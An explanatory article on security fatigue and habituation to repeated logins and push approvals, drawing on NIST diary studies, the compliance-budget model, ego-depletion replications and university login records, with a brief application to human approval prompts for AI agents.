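# Security fatigue and habituation to repeated authentication demands

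## What repeated authentication asks of people and how fatigue differs from habituation

Security fatigue is weariness with the demands of computer security, or reluctance to deal with them. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Both can develop when computer systems repeatedly require the same people to supply passwords, codes, fingerprints or approvals. People with security fatigue know that the requests are a burden and resent them, whereas people who have habituated no longer take in the requests and usually do not realize it.

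Much of the research concerns office workers and ordinary computer users. The subject now also bears on people who oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person and pause at some points for consent. An organisation that wants a dependable human check on an agent can require the overseer to prove her identity before each risky action. How often it can do this before she complies by reflex depends partly on whether fatigue, fading attention or routine causes the reflex.

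### A day of logins

When an accounts clerk types her user name and password into her laptop, she is authenticating herself, which means proving to a system that she is the person she claims to be. In *Authentication Diary Study*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) sort such proofs into something a person knows (a password), has (a smart card) or is (a fingerprint).

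To open her email, she needs a password and a second factor, which is an additional proof of identity such as a code or a small hardware key. Her company uses push approval, which sends a notification to her phone with Approve and Deny buttons, and she taps Approve. Some companies add number matching, which requires users to type the number shown on the login screen into their phone. She then stays logged in to her email until evening, but her expenses tool logs her out after an hour. The time a login stays valid before the system requires proof again is called the session lifetime, and it varies between systems.

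The clerk's company locks every computer after fifteen minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement, as NIST did when Steves and colleagues studied its staff. When she takes a long phone call, reads a contract on paper or goes to lunch, she returns to a locked screen and has to type the password again. Re-authentication means proving her identity again during or after a session for which she had already proved it. By three o'clock she has done it seven times, though nobody else has been near the laptop all day.

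While talking to a colleague, an employee gets a push notification asking her to approve a login. Her expenses tool has just timed out, so she probably triggered the request herself. She taps Approve and keeps talking.

Just before five she releases a payment of 48,000 euros to a supplier. She logged in to the bank's website an hour ago, but the site requires a fingerprint before it will send the money. This is step-up authentication, an extra or stronger proof of identity required just before a sensitive action. Her phone shows the supplier's name and the amount above the fingerprint symbol. She puts her finger on the sensor, but the bank cannot tell whether she has read the name and amount.

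### Why the requests get in the way

In *Human Factors*, a chapter of the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, Sasse and Rashid (2019) distinguish production tasks, which people regard as their work, from enabling tasks, which an organisation adds to protect its ability to keep going. Other researchers call the production task the primary task. Paying the supplier is the clerk's primary task, and the fingerprint is an enabling task she has to complete first.

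The time and effort an enabling task takes are hard to predict. In an example from Sasse and Rashid, an employee needs to look up an hourly rate in a database. If she uses the database often, entering the password takes a few seconds. If she has just come back from holiday and cannot remember it, she may spend twenty minutes getting through to a help desk, and then has to invent and memorise a new password before she can look up the rate.

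Steves and colleagues call it friction when a security task interrupts someone's primary task. People remove friction where they can. Sasse and Rashid mention employees who install "mouse-jiggling" software, which keeps the pointer moving so that the screen never locks. These employees understand the screen lock but have decided that it is too much trouble.

The kind of effort matters as well as the amount. According to Sasse and Rashid, most people would rather do extra physical work than extra mental work, especially if the physical work is routine. Copying a one-time code is mental work because the person has to hold the digits in short-term memory while looking from one display to the other. Most people can manage six digits, in two groups of three, but with longer codes they have to look back and forth. A fingerprint or a tap on Approve requires almost none of this effort, which makes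 it both less tiring and easier to do without thinking.

### The compliance budget

The best-known model of when people stop cooperating comes from Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The model that came out of the interviews runs like this:

1. A security rule calls for effort that does nothing obvious for the employee's own work.
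2. The employee weighs the costs of complying, including those she only anticipates, against the benefits to herself and to the company. Her perception of the cost counts for more than anything one could measure with a stopwatch, a point that *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the model, makes explicitly.
3. The perceived load accumulates from task to task. Passwords, encryption and software patches all draw on the same allowance.
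4. The allowance has a limit, which is the compliance budget.
5. At the limit, the compliance threshold, she no longer has the will to do what the rules require, and she starts to look for ways round them.

In shorthand, if *c* is the perceived cost of a demand and *b* its perceived benefit, the employee goes along with the *n*th demand as long as

(*c*₁ − *b*₁) + (*c*₂ − *b*₂) + … + (*cₙ* − *bₙ*) < *B*,

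where *B* is her budget. The inequality is only a gloss on a verbal model, and Steves and colleagues point out that users cannot put a number on their own budget. It does bring out some consequences. A request that takes two seconds can be the one that exhausts the budget, if enough others came before it. A request whose point the employee can see uses up less of it. And security has to share: Sasse and Rashid list safety, sustainability and diversity training among the other enabling tasks that employees face, so part of *B* may be gone before the first login.

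Seventeen interviews are good evidence that people reason this way about their own behaviour, but they do not show where the threshold is or how quickly the budget refills. Sasse and Rashid describe the budget as running down over the course of a day, which suggests that it refills overnight. Steves and colleagues, however, describe password fatigue, the exhaustion of people who have too many logins to manage, as nearly perpetual, which is hard to reconcile with a budget that sleep restores.

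A more serious limitation is that the model concerns only willingness. It explains the mouse jiggler and the shared password, but not the clerk who taps Approve in the middle of a conversation, because she complied. The tap took so little effort that she could do it a hundred times without coming near her threshold. Making requests easier protects the budget, but it gives her no reason to read them.

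### Decision fatigue and its replication record

NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* (2016), which summarises the agency's interviews with ordinary computer users, attributes security fatigue to decision fatigue. On this account, people who face more security decisions than they can manage become fatigued, then avoid decisions, pick the easiest option, act on impulse or break the rules.

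Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is mentally demanding and makes later decisions worse. This is a much stronger claim than that people get fed up. If it is true, the clerk would judge her fortieth request of the day less well than her first, and hard decisions unrelated to security would also worsen her judgement.

*Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* traces the concept of decision fatigue to the psychologist Roy Baumeister's strength model of self-control. In that model, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Baumeister and his co-authors named this reduced state ego depletion in 1998. In the usual experiment, some participants do a task that demands self-control while the others do an easier version. Everyone then does a second demanding task, and if the model is right, the first group should do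 worse on it.

For years, studies seemed to support ego depletion, the idea that exerting self-control leaves people less able to exert it afterwards. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a meta-analysis that pooled 83 earlier studies and found a medium to large effect. Other researchers reanalysed the same data, allowing for the tendency of small studies to be published only when they find an effect, and could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested 2,141 people in 23 laboratories and also did not find the effect.

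Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objected that the replication's depleting task was too weak. In Baumeister's original task, participants first get into the habit of crossing out every letter *e* on a page, then have to resist that habit when the rules become more complicated. The replication used the complicated rules without first establishing the habit. The objection is fair, since the task tests self-control mainly by making participants resist a habit.

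Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, largely met it. They had experts in depletion research propose the tasks, and in one of their two procedures everyone crossed out every *e* on a first sheet before the groups received different instructions. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. The difference between the groups was *d* = 0.06, or six hundredths of a standard deviation, and was not statistically significant. At that size, a random member of the depleted group would do worse than a random member of the other group about 52 times in 100. The data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was the moderate effect the team had specified in advance.

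Vohs and colleagues' preregistered exclusion rules removed 30% of the participants. When everyone was included, the effect was statistically significant, at *d* = 0.08. It also appeared larger among people who reported more fatigue. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, replied that the study does not settle the question either way. Some other preregistered experiments have found significant effects, though smaller than expected, according to the review of the dispute in *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards*. The effect may therefore exist, but it looks far too small to explain why people approve phone notifications without reading them.

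*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) tested for fatigue during real shifts, which are arguably a better test than a few minutes of crossing out letters. The study covered nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rated how urgently each caller needed care. In the early afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and take calls from the same pool of patients in near-random order. By then the morning nurses had worked for about six and a half hours and handled some 26 calls, compared with little more than half an hour and four calls for the afternoon nurses. Andersson and colleagues also compared calls just before and just after breaks. They predicted that tired nurses would fall back on the rating they most often gave to that type of call, and would rate cases as more urgent out of caution. They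 found neither effect, and in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it did.

The first of those predictions is close to the worry about authentication, since someone who approves prompts without thinking also falls back on a usual answer. But every call involves a new patient with a new story, whereas push notifications look alike and nearly all of them are harmless. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that a long run of decisions impairs judgement in general, but has little bearing on how repeated, similar prompts affect attention. In their pilot data, Andersson and colleagues found a pattern by time of day that could have been mistaken for decision fatigue, and they set it aside because the mix of patients also changes over the day. The mix of logins presumably changes too, so a similar pattern in login records could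 also be mistaken for fatigue.

Nobody in this dispute denies that long mental effort is tiring and unpleasant, or that people who have had enough look for the easiest way out. The compliance budget depends only on these two points, not on a mental resource that runs low and impairs every later decision.

### Fatigue, habituation and habit

People can habituate without feeling resentful or exhausted. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes habituation as a very basic form of learning in which an organism filters out stimuli that have led to nothing important in the past. Biologists have found it in single-celled protozoa as well as in people. It happens without awareness and saves energy for things that matter.

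Habit differs from habituation in that it concerns what a person does rather than what she notices. Vance and colleagues adopt a definition of habits as "learned sequences of acts that have become automatic responses to specific cues". The clerk types her password automatically when she sees the lock screen because doing so has got her back to work hundreds of times. A security warning may produce only habituation, since she can often ignore it. An authentication request stays until she responds, so it also trains the response. The result can be reflexive approval, in which she completes or approves a request without taking in what it says.

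The term "alarm fatigue" blurs these differences, because it usually describes people who have stopped reacting to unreliable alarms, which is habituation. Sasse and Rashid explain that the brain filters out signals it has classed as irrelevant before they reach conscious processing. They add that people who have learned to dismiss one kind of warning will also dismiss others that look or sound like it, and that alarm fatigue can be expected even when only 10% of alarms are false. Most authentication requests are far more monotonous than that, and the clerk may go for years without seeing a push notification she ought to refuse.

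Each process calls for a different remedy.

| | Does she notice it? | A night's rest | A new look for the request | Fewer requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Yes | Should relieve it, at least for a while | Should not help, and gives her one more thing to read | Should relieve it directly |
| Habituation | No | Attention partly recovers | Attention falls more slowly | Attention gets time to recover |
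| Habit | Perhaps afterwards | Should make no difference | Should help only if it removes the cue or changes the action | Keeps a routine from forming, though an old one may persist |

The row on habituation has the firmest support. Over a week of brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that attention to repeated warnings partly recovered overnight and fell more slowly when the warnings varied in appearance. They studied warnings, so applying their findings to login requests is an inference. The entry on fewer requests in the habit row draws on Sasse and Rashid, who observe that frequent tasks become automatic, while people do rare ones consciously, step by step. The rest of that row and the row on fatigue follow from the definitions of the terms, and experiments could show that they are wrong.

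A remedy for security fatigue can make habituation worse. To reduce fatigue, NIST advises limiting the number of decisions, making the right action simple and designing for consistent decisions. Fewer requests should help with both fatigue and habituation. Simplicity and consistency are more doubtful, because a simple action that never varies easily becomes a habit. Parkin, Krol and colleagues described this trade-off in a paper for USENIX's *Workshop on Security Fatigue* (2016). Conscious attention lets people adapt to new situations but is tiring and prone to error, while routines save effort but may cause people to miss signs that a case is different.

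Fatigue and habituation also differ in how they can be detected. Interviews can reveal fatigue because people notice it and readily complain about it. Vance and colleagues argue that self-reports are not useful for detecting habituation, since people may not realise it is happening. A lack of complaints about login requests may therefore mean that employees have stopped noticing them.

### Proof of identity and judgement of an action

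Whether responding by reflex does any harm depends on the purpose of the request. Authentication is meant to establish who is there. When the clerk unlocks her laptop for the seventh time without thinking, the password still protects it, because a stranger at her desk would not have known it. Similarly, the fingerprint she gives by reflex before the payment still proves that she was present.

The clerk's fingerprint does not show that she judged the payment. If someone had swapped the supplier's account for their own, a careful clerk might have caught it, but an inattentive one would have supplied an equally valid fingerprint. The bank's record would not distinguish careful approval from inattentive approval. Step-up authentication before a sensitive action can cause confusion because one gesture is used to mean both "this is me" and "I want this to happen", and the sensor can check only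 the first.

With push approval, proof of identity depends on the user's judgement, and approving by reflex can undermine both. The tap shows that somebody with access to the phone pressed Approve, and the system treats this as proof that the phone's owner is logging in. That inference holds only if the owner approves her own logins and no others. When the notification arrived during the clerk's conversation, she assumed that her expenses tool had caused it. If someone else had been trying her password at that moment, the system would have taken her tap as proof that the stranger was her.

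AI agents introduce the opposite kind of request, one that requires judgement but usually no proof of identity. In a permission prompt, an agent asks a person to consent to one action, such as deleting a folder or sending an email. If an organisation adds a fingerprint check to the prompt, it gets better evidence of who consented, but not of whether that person read the request, unless the extra step slows them down enough to look.

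Judgement is also harder to measure than identity. The simplest measure is the approval rate, the share of all requests that people approve, but the catch rate, the share of harmful requests that they refuse, is more informative. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. An overseer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100% and a catch rate of zero, while one who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones has an approval rate of 99% and a catch rate of 100%. A log of approvals barely distinguishes these overseers, and calculating their catch rates requires knowing which requests were harmful, which nobody knows in ordinary use.

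## Diaries, interviews and surveys of people who log in many times a day

Researchers can study how people put up with repeated login requests by interviewing them or having them keep a diary of their logins. They learn more about fatigue than about habituation this way, because a diarist has to notice a login before she can write it down.

### One day at NIST

Steves and colleagues asked NIST employees to record, for 24 hours, every time they had to prove who they were, whether to a computer or to a guard at the gate. Twenty-five people volunteered, 23 kept a usable diary, and the researchers interviewed 22 of those within the following month. For each event, participants noted the time, the device, what they were logging in to, any memory aid they used, anything that went wrong, and how frustrated they were on a scale from 1 to 5. They could leave out personal logins.

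Thirteen of the participants were researchers with a background in computer science, two ran IT systems, and only two had administrative support jobs comparable to the accounts clerk's, so the group was not typical of office workers. When people like this lose track of their passwords, a lack of technical skill is probably not the reason. But they volunteered in response to an email asking for help with a study of logins, which may well have attracted people who had something to say about the subject.

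The 23 diaries contained 528 authentication events, an average of 23 per person, with a range of 4 to 40. About four in five events were related to work, and the busiest time was around nine in the morning. Access to computers and the office network accounted for 43% of events, application software, from time sheets to online banking, for 25%, email for 10%, and doors and gates for 9%.

Participants mostly entered passwords and user names. They used PINs, badges, fingerprints and six-digit codes from remote-access tokens much less often. The diaries contain no push approvals. The study is therefore mainly about the effort of remembering and typing secrets, and is much less relevant to requests that people can answer with a tap.

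Participants had problems in 48 events, or 9.1%. In half of these they mistyped a password, and in another seven they used the wrong one. Three participants had about half of the problems, and eight had none. After a problem, participants usually tried again at once (30 of the 43 actions they took), and only one person gave up.

A failure rate this high does not seem unique to NIST. In *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson (2016) had 26 people use a wearable digital diary to record a wider range of logins, including phones, websites, doors and cars. They found that systems rejected the legitimate user 3% to 12% of the time across many types of authentication. At the NIST rate, someone who logs in 23 times a day has about two failed logins, so a second request straight after the first is normal and few people will question it.

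One participant's diary gives a small example of how this kind of learning happens. The office email program requested login details five times that day for no reason the participant could see. Steves and colleagues traced such requests to a software fault that produced a pop-up when someone logged in with a smartcard and later unlocked the computer with a password. The pop-up did not need an answer, so the participant closed it each time and carried on working. Closing it was the right response, but it also gave the participant practice in dismissing security prompts that make no sense.

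The average of 23 depends heavily on what counts as a login. Steves and colleagues removed an entry for unlocking a car with a remote key because a key does not identify the person holding it. Mare and colleagues counted car keys and other physical tokens, which made up a quarter of their participants' authentications. Applying the average to another workplace, or comparing it with a count from another study, therefore requires checking the definition first.

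### Frustration and the screen lock

The fifteen-minute screen lock was one of the most common complaints in the NIST interviews. Ten participants said it frustrated them even when the login itself went smoothly. It often came on while they were sitting at the computer, reading or thinking. One described having to keep a mental timer to touch the keyboard every ten minutes. Several felt that the computer should recognize them by then.

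In the diaries, however, participants rated their frustration with logging in to their own computers at an average of only 1.69 out of 5, and with logging in to the NIST network at 1.89. Many of the network logins were probably also screen unlocks. Steves and colleagues explain the mismatch by saying that each unlock is a small burden, but people resent the total. The compliance budget would predict the same result.

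I would be easy to make too much of these ratings, though.

The diary form labelled the middle of the scale "Neutral", but some participants evidently treated the numbers as a simple measure of annoyance. One person entered zeros, and three gave no ratings. Others complained in the interview about events they had not rated in the diary. When Steves and colleagues combined several measures into an overall disruption score, they gave the participants' own ratings a weight of only 20%. The score classed 88% of events as mildly disruptive and 4% as very disruptive, but the researchers had no data on which to base the weights, so the exact percentages mean little.

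The ratings are more useful for comparing kinds of login. Frustration rose with the number of items a participant had to supply, from 1.58 for one item to 2.36 for four. Remote access was a particular nuisance because employees had to enter a user name, a PIN and a code that changed every sixty seconds, then another user name and password. If the code expired during processing, they had to start again. Online banking had the highest average frustration rating of any application, 3.5, although none of the five logins failed.

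Steves and colleagues also list each participant's number of logins and average frustration rating, but there is no obvious point at which people have had enough. All six people who gave ratings and had 15 logins or fewer averaged 1.6 or below. The fourteen with 17 or more had averages ranging from 0.65 to 5, and someone with 39 logins averaged only 1.53. Across all twenty, the correlation between logins and frustration is about 0.3, which could easily be chance in a group this small. Having few logins seems to keep people content, although some people with many are content too. Mare and colleagues likewise found that behaviour and opinions varied greatly between participants, and they doubted that any one solution would please everyone.

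Some of this variation may come from past bad experiences. One participant, who looked after part of the NIST network, did a routine restore of a device from a backup and found that the password no longer worked. The restore had brought back a very old password, and a major section of the network was down for the three hours or so it took to work this out. Steves and colleagues theorize that people who have been through something like this approach even simple logins with some dread. That is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of stories.

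### Interviews that were not about fatigue

In 2016, Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and two colleagues published NIST's analysis of security fatigue, using interviews that were not designed to study it. *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online* (McNeil, 2016) dates the interviews to January to March 2011, and *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* (Internet Society, 2016) also gives 2011. The 40 participants came from the Washington area and central Pennsylvania and ranged in age from their twenties to their sixties. Interviewers asked them about their online activities, views of computer security, and knowledge of security icons, tools and terms.

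None of the interview questions mentioned fatigue, but the researchers noticed weariness in the transcripts, reread them to code for it, and found it in 25 of the 40 interviews, according to the Internet Society. They recognised it by signs such as resignation, fatalism, a sense of lost control, playing down the risks and avoiding decisions. People said they were tired of remembering user names and passwords, and disliked being locked out of their own accounts over a typing error.

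These complaints came up unprompted, which is a strength because no interviewer had suggested the idea. But 25 out of 40 is not an estimate of how many people have security fatigue, because nobody asked the other fifteen, who may have been just as tired. The researchers also had fatigue in mind when they recoded the transcripts, which makes it easier to interpret an ambiguous remark as weariness.

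The interviewees were also tired of much more than logging in. Some of the complaints quoted from the study are about virus warnings and constant advice to watch out for one thing or another, which an employer would not reduce by halving the number of logins.

It is harder to know what to make of the people who played down the risks. One interviewee, quoted by the Internet Society, did not work for the State Department and was happy for anyone to steal an email about making blueberry muffins. Stanton and his colleagues treat this attitude as a sign of fatigue. But someone who sees nothing worth stealing will find security measures pointless from the very first request, without having to get tired of them. The researchers argue that fatigue reinforces people's belief that security advice brings them no benefit. The belief could just as well produce the fatigue, and a single interview cannot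 show which came first. (The muffin baker is mistaken in any case. As the Internet Society points out, attackers can take over an ordinary person's computer and use it to attack others.)

NIST says its advice to make security decisions fewer, simpler and more consistent came from these interviews. The recommendations are sensible responses to the complaints, but the researchers did not test them. One example is to let employees log in at work with either a password or an identity card. Some employees would no doubt welcome the choice, but it gives them another decision to make.

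### What people do about it

*The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), a second paper on the NIST diaries, divides the participants' ways of coping into managing logins and avoiding them. One participant did both, trying to log in as rarely as possible and, once logged in, occasionally clicking "check mail" so that the session would not time out.

That division describes how employees save themselves effort. The effect on security matters more to an employer, and by that measure the same habits are grouped differently. Some make a password easier to guess or steal, and others leave a session open to anyone who walks up to the computer. Avoiding a login altogether usually doesn't harm security, but it leaves work undone. A few ways of coping are good ideas.

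The table shows how many participants Steves and colleagues counted as reporting each of the most common habits. The last column is a judgement about security based on how each habit works.

| Habit | Participants, out of 23 | Likely effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| Writing passwords down, on paper or in a file | 16 | Depends on who can get at the note or file |
| Letting a browser or other program store passwords | 12 | Depends on who can use the computer |
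| Keeping most of an old password and changing a part | At least 5 | Harmful, since the old password gives away much of the new one |
| Using a password manager | 5 | Good, if the master password is strong |
| Using a fingerprint reader | 4 | Little change at NIST, where the password still existed underneath |
| Using one password wherever possible | At least 2 | Harmful, since one theft opens several accounts |

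#### Risky shortcuts

NIST told new employees to use a different password for every application. Several participants reused passwords anyway, and one created a "universal" password that met the strictest rules so that it would work everywhere. Others changed only one character at each renewal, from "a" to "b" or from "1" to "2". Two people shifted every character of their password one key along the keyboard.

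Applications had different rules about password length and special characters, and passwords expired on different schedules. Many participants therefore renewed all their passwords whenever one was about to expire, which took one of them anywhere from half an hour to a whole day. Rarely used passwords caused the most trouble because they could expire between uses. One participant who seldom travelled found the travel expenses account locked every time, and calculated that keeping it open would mean changing the password six times in a year without a single trip.

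Steves and colleagues conclude that participants were following the rules exactly without thinking about their purpose. Someone who changes a "1" in their password to a "2" when a ninety-day policy requires a new one has complied fully, but an attacker who knows the old password will probably guess the new one within a few attempts.

#### Keeping sessions open

To stop the screen from locking, participants jiggled the mouse, occasionally pressed a key or carried the laptop around with them. They joked about using software to move the pointer or a toy drinking bird to tap a key. One had looked into a five-dollar USB device that imitates mouse movements and was tempted, but decided not to try to get around the lock.

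The harm this does depends on where the employee is. A person who nudges the mouse while reading at her desk loses no security, because she can see anyone who approaches. The lock is meant for when she has left the room, and the device and the software would defeat it then, because they keep moving the pointer whether or not anyone is there. Carrying the laptop along is about as safe as locking it, but rather less convenient.

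#### Avoiding work that needs a login

Most of the problems that participants described affected their work. Two gave up their NIST laptops because of the extra login for the encrypted disk. Sasse and colleagues report that employees without a laptop were out of reach on business trips, so coworkers sometimes waited several days for a reply. Others worked from home less or checked their email less often while away, and two said they avoided travelling because of the remote login. One no longer tried to develop software with people at other institutions.

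Some of the losses were smaller and harder to see. One participant described having an idea at home in the evening and leaving it until the next day, because fetching the token and logging in was only worthwhile for half an hour's work or more. Participants also saved up tasks to do in one session. None of this breaks a rule or would show up in a count of security incidents, so an organisation could conclude that its strict login policy was working well while its staff got less done.

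Steves and colleagues think that participants gave up productivity because they cared too much about NIST's security to compromise it. This may well be true of people who work at a standards agency, but NIST was running the study, and the researchers acknowledge that participants were cautious about criticising its security. Although participants could hand in their diaries in unmarked envelopes, some worried that the IT department would ban their ways of coping if it found out. The counts of risky habits are therefore best read as minimums. Employees who feel less loyal to their organisation might well take more shortcuts and give up less work.

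#### Sensible coping

A password manager saves effort without making passwords weaker. It stores them encrypted behind one master password and fills them in when needed, so users don't need to choose passwords they can remember. Steves and colleagues used a model of keystrokes and mental steps to estimate that a practised user takes about 14 seconds to log in to a web-based email account by hand and about 5 with a password manager. Sasse and colleagues add that people are less likely to lose their train of thought with a password manager. Some participants had logged in to a system and found they had forgotten what they wanted to do there.

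The objection to password managers is that anyone who obtains the master password gets all the stored passwords. Participants had the same worry about single sign-on, in which one login opens many applications, but many still wanted it and said they would accept a longer password in return. The worry is fair, but for most people the realistic alternative is a handful of similar passwords, and someone who steals one of those can more easily guess the rest.

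Writing passwords down is safer than its reputation suggests. NIST's policy allowed it as long as employees kept the passwords safe, and some participants encrypted the file or kept the list in a secure place. A remote attacker cannot read a list in a locked drawer. But a note stuck to the screen is unsafe, because the people in the room can read it and the screen lock is meant to keep them out.

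Easier logins can bring their own problems, as happened with the fingerprint readers at NIST. Participants who used a reader still had an ordinary password, which expired every ninety days. One participant, whose finger the reader often failed to recognise even after they applied moisturiser, had used the password so rarely that they could no longer remember it.

### Logins that people do not notice

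Before the diary day, many NIST participants asked for extra forms because they expected to log in more often than the forms had room for. Afterwards, when interviewers asked what had surprised them, several said they had logged in far less often than they expected. A few said the opposite, but overestimates were much more common.

Steves and colleagues suggest that the emotional burden of logging in makes it seem more frequent and more laborious than it is. Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor who studied multitasking, offered them a similar explanation. He suspected that people have a reason to play down the drawbacks of multitasking because they choose to do it, but have no such reason with login interruptions, which they don't choose. If this is right, complaints about logins are a poor guide to how many there are, and an organisation could reduce resentment by making logins less unpleasant,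 even if they stayed just as frequent.

The researchers also suggest that keeping a diary changed what people did. A few participants said they had locked their computers more often than usual when leaving their desks. This surely happened, but it would have produced extra logins, so it cannot explain the low totals.

A simpler possibility is that the diaries were incomplete. Seven of the 20 people who recorded events on the NIST campus did not record showing their badge at the gate, which the researchers counted as authentication. Nobody recorded the logins that NIST's partial single sign-on system handled automatically, which people would notice only when the system failed. Steves and colleagues suspect that the true number of logins was higher than 23 a day. If so, the participants' expectations may have been more accurate than their diaries, but this can't be checked without an independent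 count.

Participants were probably more likely to leave routine logins out of their diaries than failed ones, which are easier to remember. They told the interviewers that they were normally much less aware of logging in than they were on the diary day. From such remarks, Steves and colleagues infer that people can come to log in automatically, noticing only when a problem interrupts them. If participants did leave out more routine logins, the diaries overstate the share of logins that go wrong and understate the share that people complete without thinking. A wearable diary like the one Mare and colleagues used is within reach at the moment of login, but the wearer still has to realise that there is something to record.

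People sometimes know that they have stopped paying attention. One interviewee in the 2011 study felt "desensitized" to virus warnings and no longer took any notice of them. Someone like this can report the general habit but not the individual warnings they left unread. The accounts clerk could likewise tell an interviewer, probably correctly, that she approves login requests on her phone without much thought. But she could not say how many of last month's requests came from someone else, because she assumed each one was her own when she approved it.

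## Login records: time lost, failed attempts and weaker passwords

A login server records every attempt, including those people forget to enter in a diary. In *DuoLungo*, Prapty and Tsudik (2026) used nine months of these records from the University of California, Irvine, to measure how long push approvals take. Between August 2024 and April 2025, about 2,560 people logged in to a cluster of Linux computers there. Nearly all were students, most of them in computer science or a related subject. After they typed a password, Duo, Cisco's second-factor service, sent an approval request to their phone.

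### How long an approval takes

The server logged when it accepted the password and when the approval came back, and Prapty and Tsudik subtracted the first time from the second. The difference includes how long the notification took to reach the phone and how long the person took to find the phone, unlock it and tap, but not the time spent typing the password. They measured only successful logins, and requests expired after a minute, so no measured delay could be longer than that.

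The researchers obtained 16,851 approval delays, with a mean of 9.29 seconds and a median of 6.89. A few slow approvals had raised the mean, so they removed the slowest 5%, those above 24.71 seconds. The remaining approvals had a median of 6.67 seconds and a mean of 7.82, which they report as the time an approval takes.

Trimming is reasonable for describing a typical approval, but not for adding up lost time. The two means imply that the roughly 840 discarded approvals took about 37 seconds each and made up a fifth of all the time people spent. A student who had to dig her phone out of a bag still lost those seconds, so the untrimmed mean of 9.29 seconds is the right one for calculating a total.

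Prapty and Tsudik also invited 800 of these people to take a survey, and 57 did. Duo scored 70, which counts as "Good", on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire of ten statements scored from 0 to 100. Most respondents found Duo easy to use, and most also found it annoying.

Respondents' annoyance had no visible connection with how long they waited. Those who strongly agreed that Duo was annoying waited 7.33 seconds on average, and those who strongly disagreed waited 7.98. A survey of 57 people is too small to detect a weak connection. Some respondents complained about having to approve logins several times a day, and the NIST diarists had a similar complaint about the screen lock. If the number of requests matters more than how long each one takes, making each approval a second or two faster will do little to reduce annoyance.

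### Failed logins and their aftermath

At Irvine, the second factor failed after 1,913 of 43,939 correct password entries (4.35%). In 1,624 of these failures, nobody answered the request within a minute. Another 242 involved disabled accounts or people who had not set up a working second factor. In 42 cases someone pressed Deny, and in five someone entered a wrong code. The time-outs were probably due more to missing phones than to reluctance. Of the 25 survey respondents who had been unable to log in because of Duo, 16 said they did not have their phone with them.

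Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, found slightly higher failure rates in a much larger set of records. They analysed 37.5 million log entries from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and the University of California, Berkeley, both of which made Duo compulsory in 2018. More than one in twenty attempts to use a second factor failed or ended when the user gave up. In almost half of the failures at Berkeley the user cancelled the request, in about a quarter nobody answered it, and in a sixth the user entered a wrong code.

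The failure rate varied with the kind of second factor. Push approvals failed about 5% to 6% of the time. Codes sent by text message failed 7% of the time at Illinois and 12% at Berkeley. Security keys, small devices that the user plugs in and touches, failed in fewer than 1% of attempts at both universities. But people chose their own second factor, so the owners of security keys may have been more practised or better organised.

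Users recovered from most failures in about a minute. But for the slowest fifth of users, the typical gap between a failed login and the next successful one lasted until at least the following day. That gap is a poor measure of lost work, because someone who gives up at five o'clock and logs in again at nine the next morning may have lost none. Even a short failure can make users lose track of what they were doing, which login records don't show. One user told the Illinois help desk that, after two failed attempts, the third had worked, "But I have forgotten why I was going to the wiki."

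Averages also obscure the worst cases. *Just Take It! Exploring 2FA Usability Challenges Through Authentication Log Analysis* (Greenenwald and Patil, 2024) examined runs of failed logins at Indiana University, grouping attempts made less than half an hour apart. The longest run had 23 consecutive failures. This was a short student project, and Greenenwald and Patil acknowledged problems in processing the data, so this figure is better treated as an anecdote than as a statistic.

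Some people at Illinois avoided the second factor by using temporary bypass codes, which the university issued to those who had, for example, left their phone at home. Each code worked for three days. Only about 5% of users ever used one, but a few used them routinely until they reached the annual limit, and one person skipped the second factor 198 times. When the help desk issues the codes, the security of such an account depends on the questions staff ask before issuing one.

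#### Number matching and time away

Hastings, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication*, compared logins at a university before and after it replaced plain push approval with number matching. The change came between two academic years, and they used data from mid-November to the end of May in each. With the phone app, the share of logins that failed rose from 10.2% to 17.9%, and the mean time between a failed login and the next attempt rose from 34.9 to 81.3 minutes. The average login took less than a second longer, so a study that timed only the logins would have missed almost all of these changes.

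The figures for time away appear to be averages over all logins with the app, with successful ones counted as zero, because at least nine in ten logins in the first year involved no time away. If so, the average absence after a failed login rose from 5.7 hours before the change to 7.6 hours after it. Absences that long must include many evenings and nights. Most of the increase in the overall average, from 34.9 to 81.3 minutes, would then come from more failures rather than longer absences.

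The university changed nothing about logins with text-message codes, yet their failure rate rose from 2.6% to 4.8% and their mean time away from 10.3 to 24.3 minutes. Both increases are proportionally as large as those for the app, so something besides number matching may have made logging in harder in the second year.

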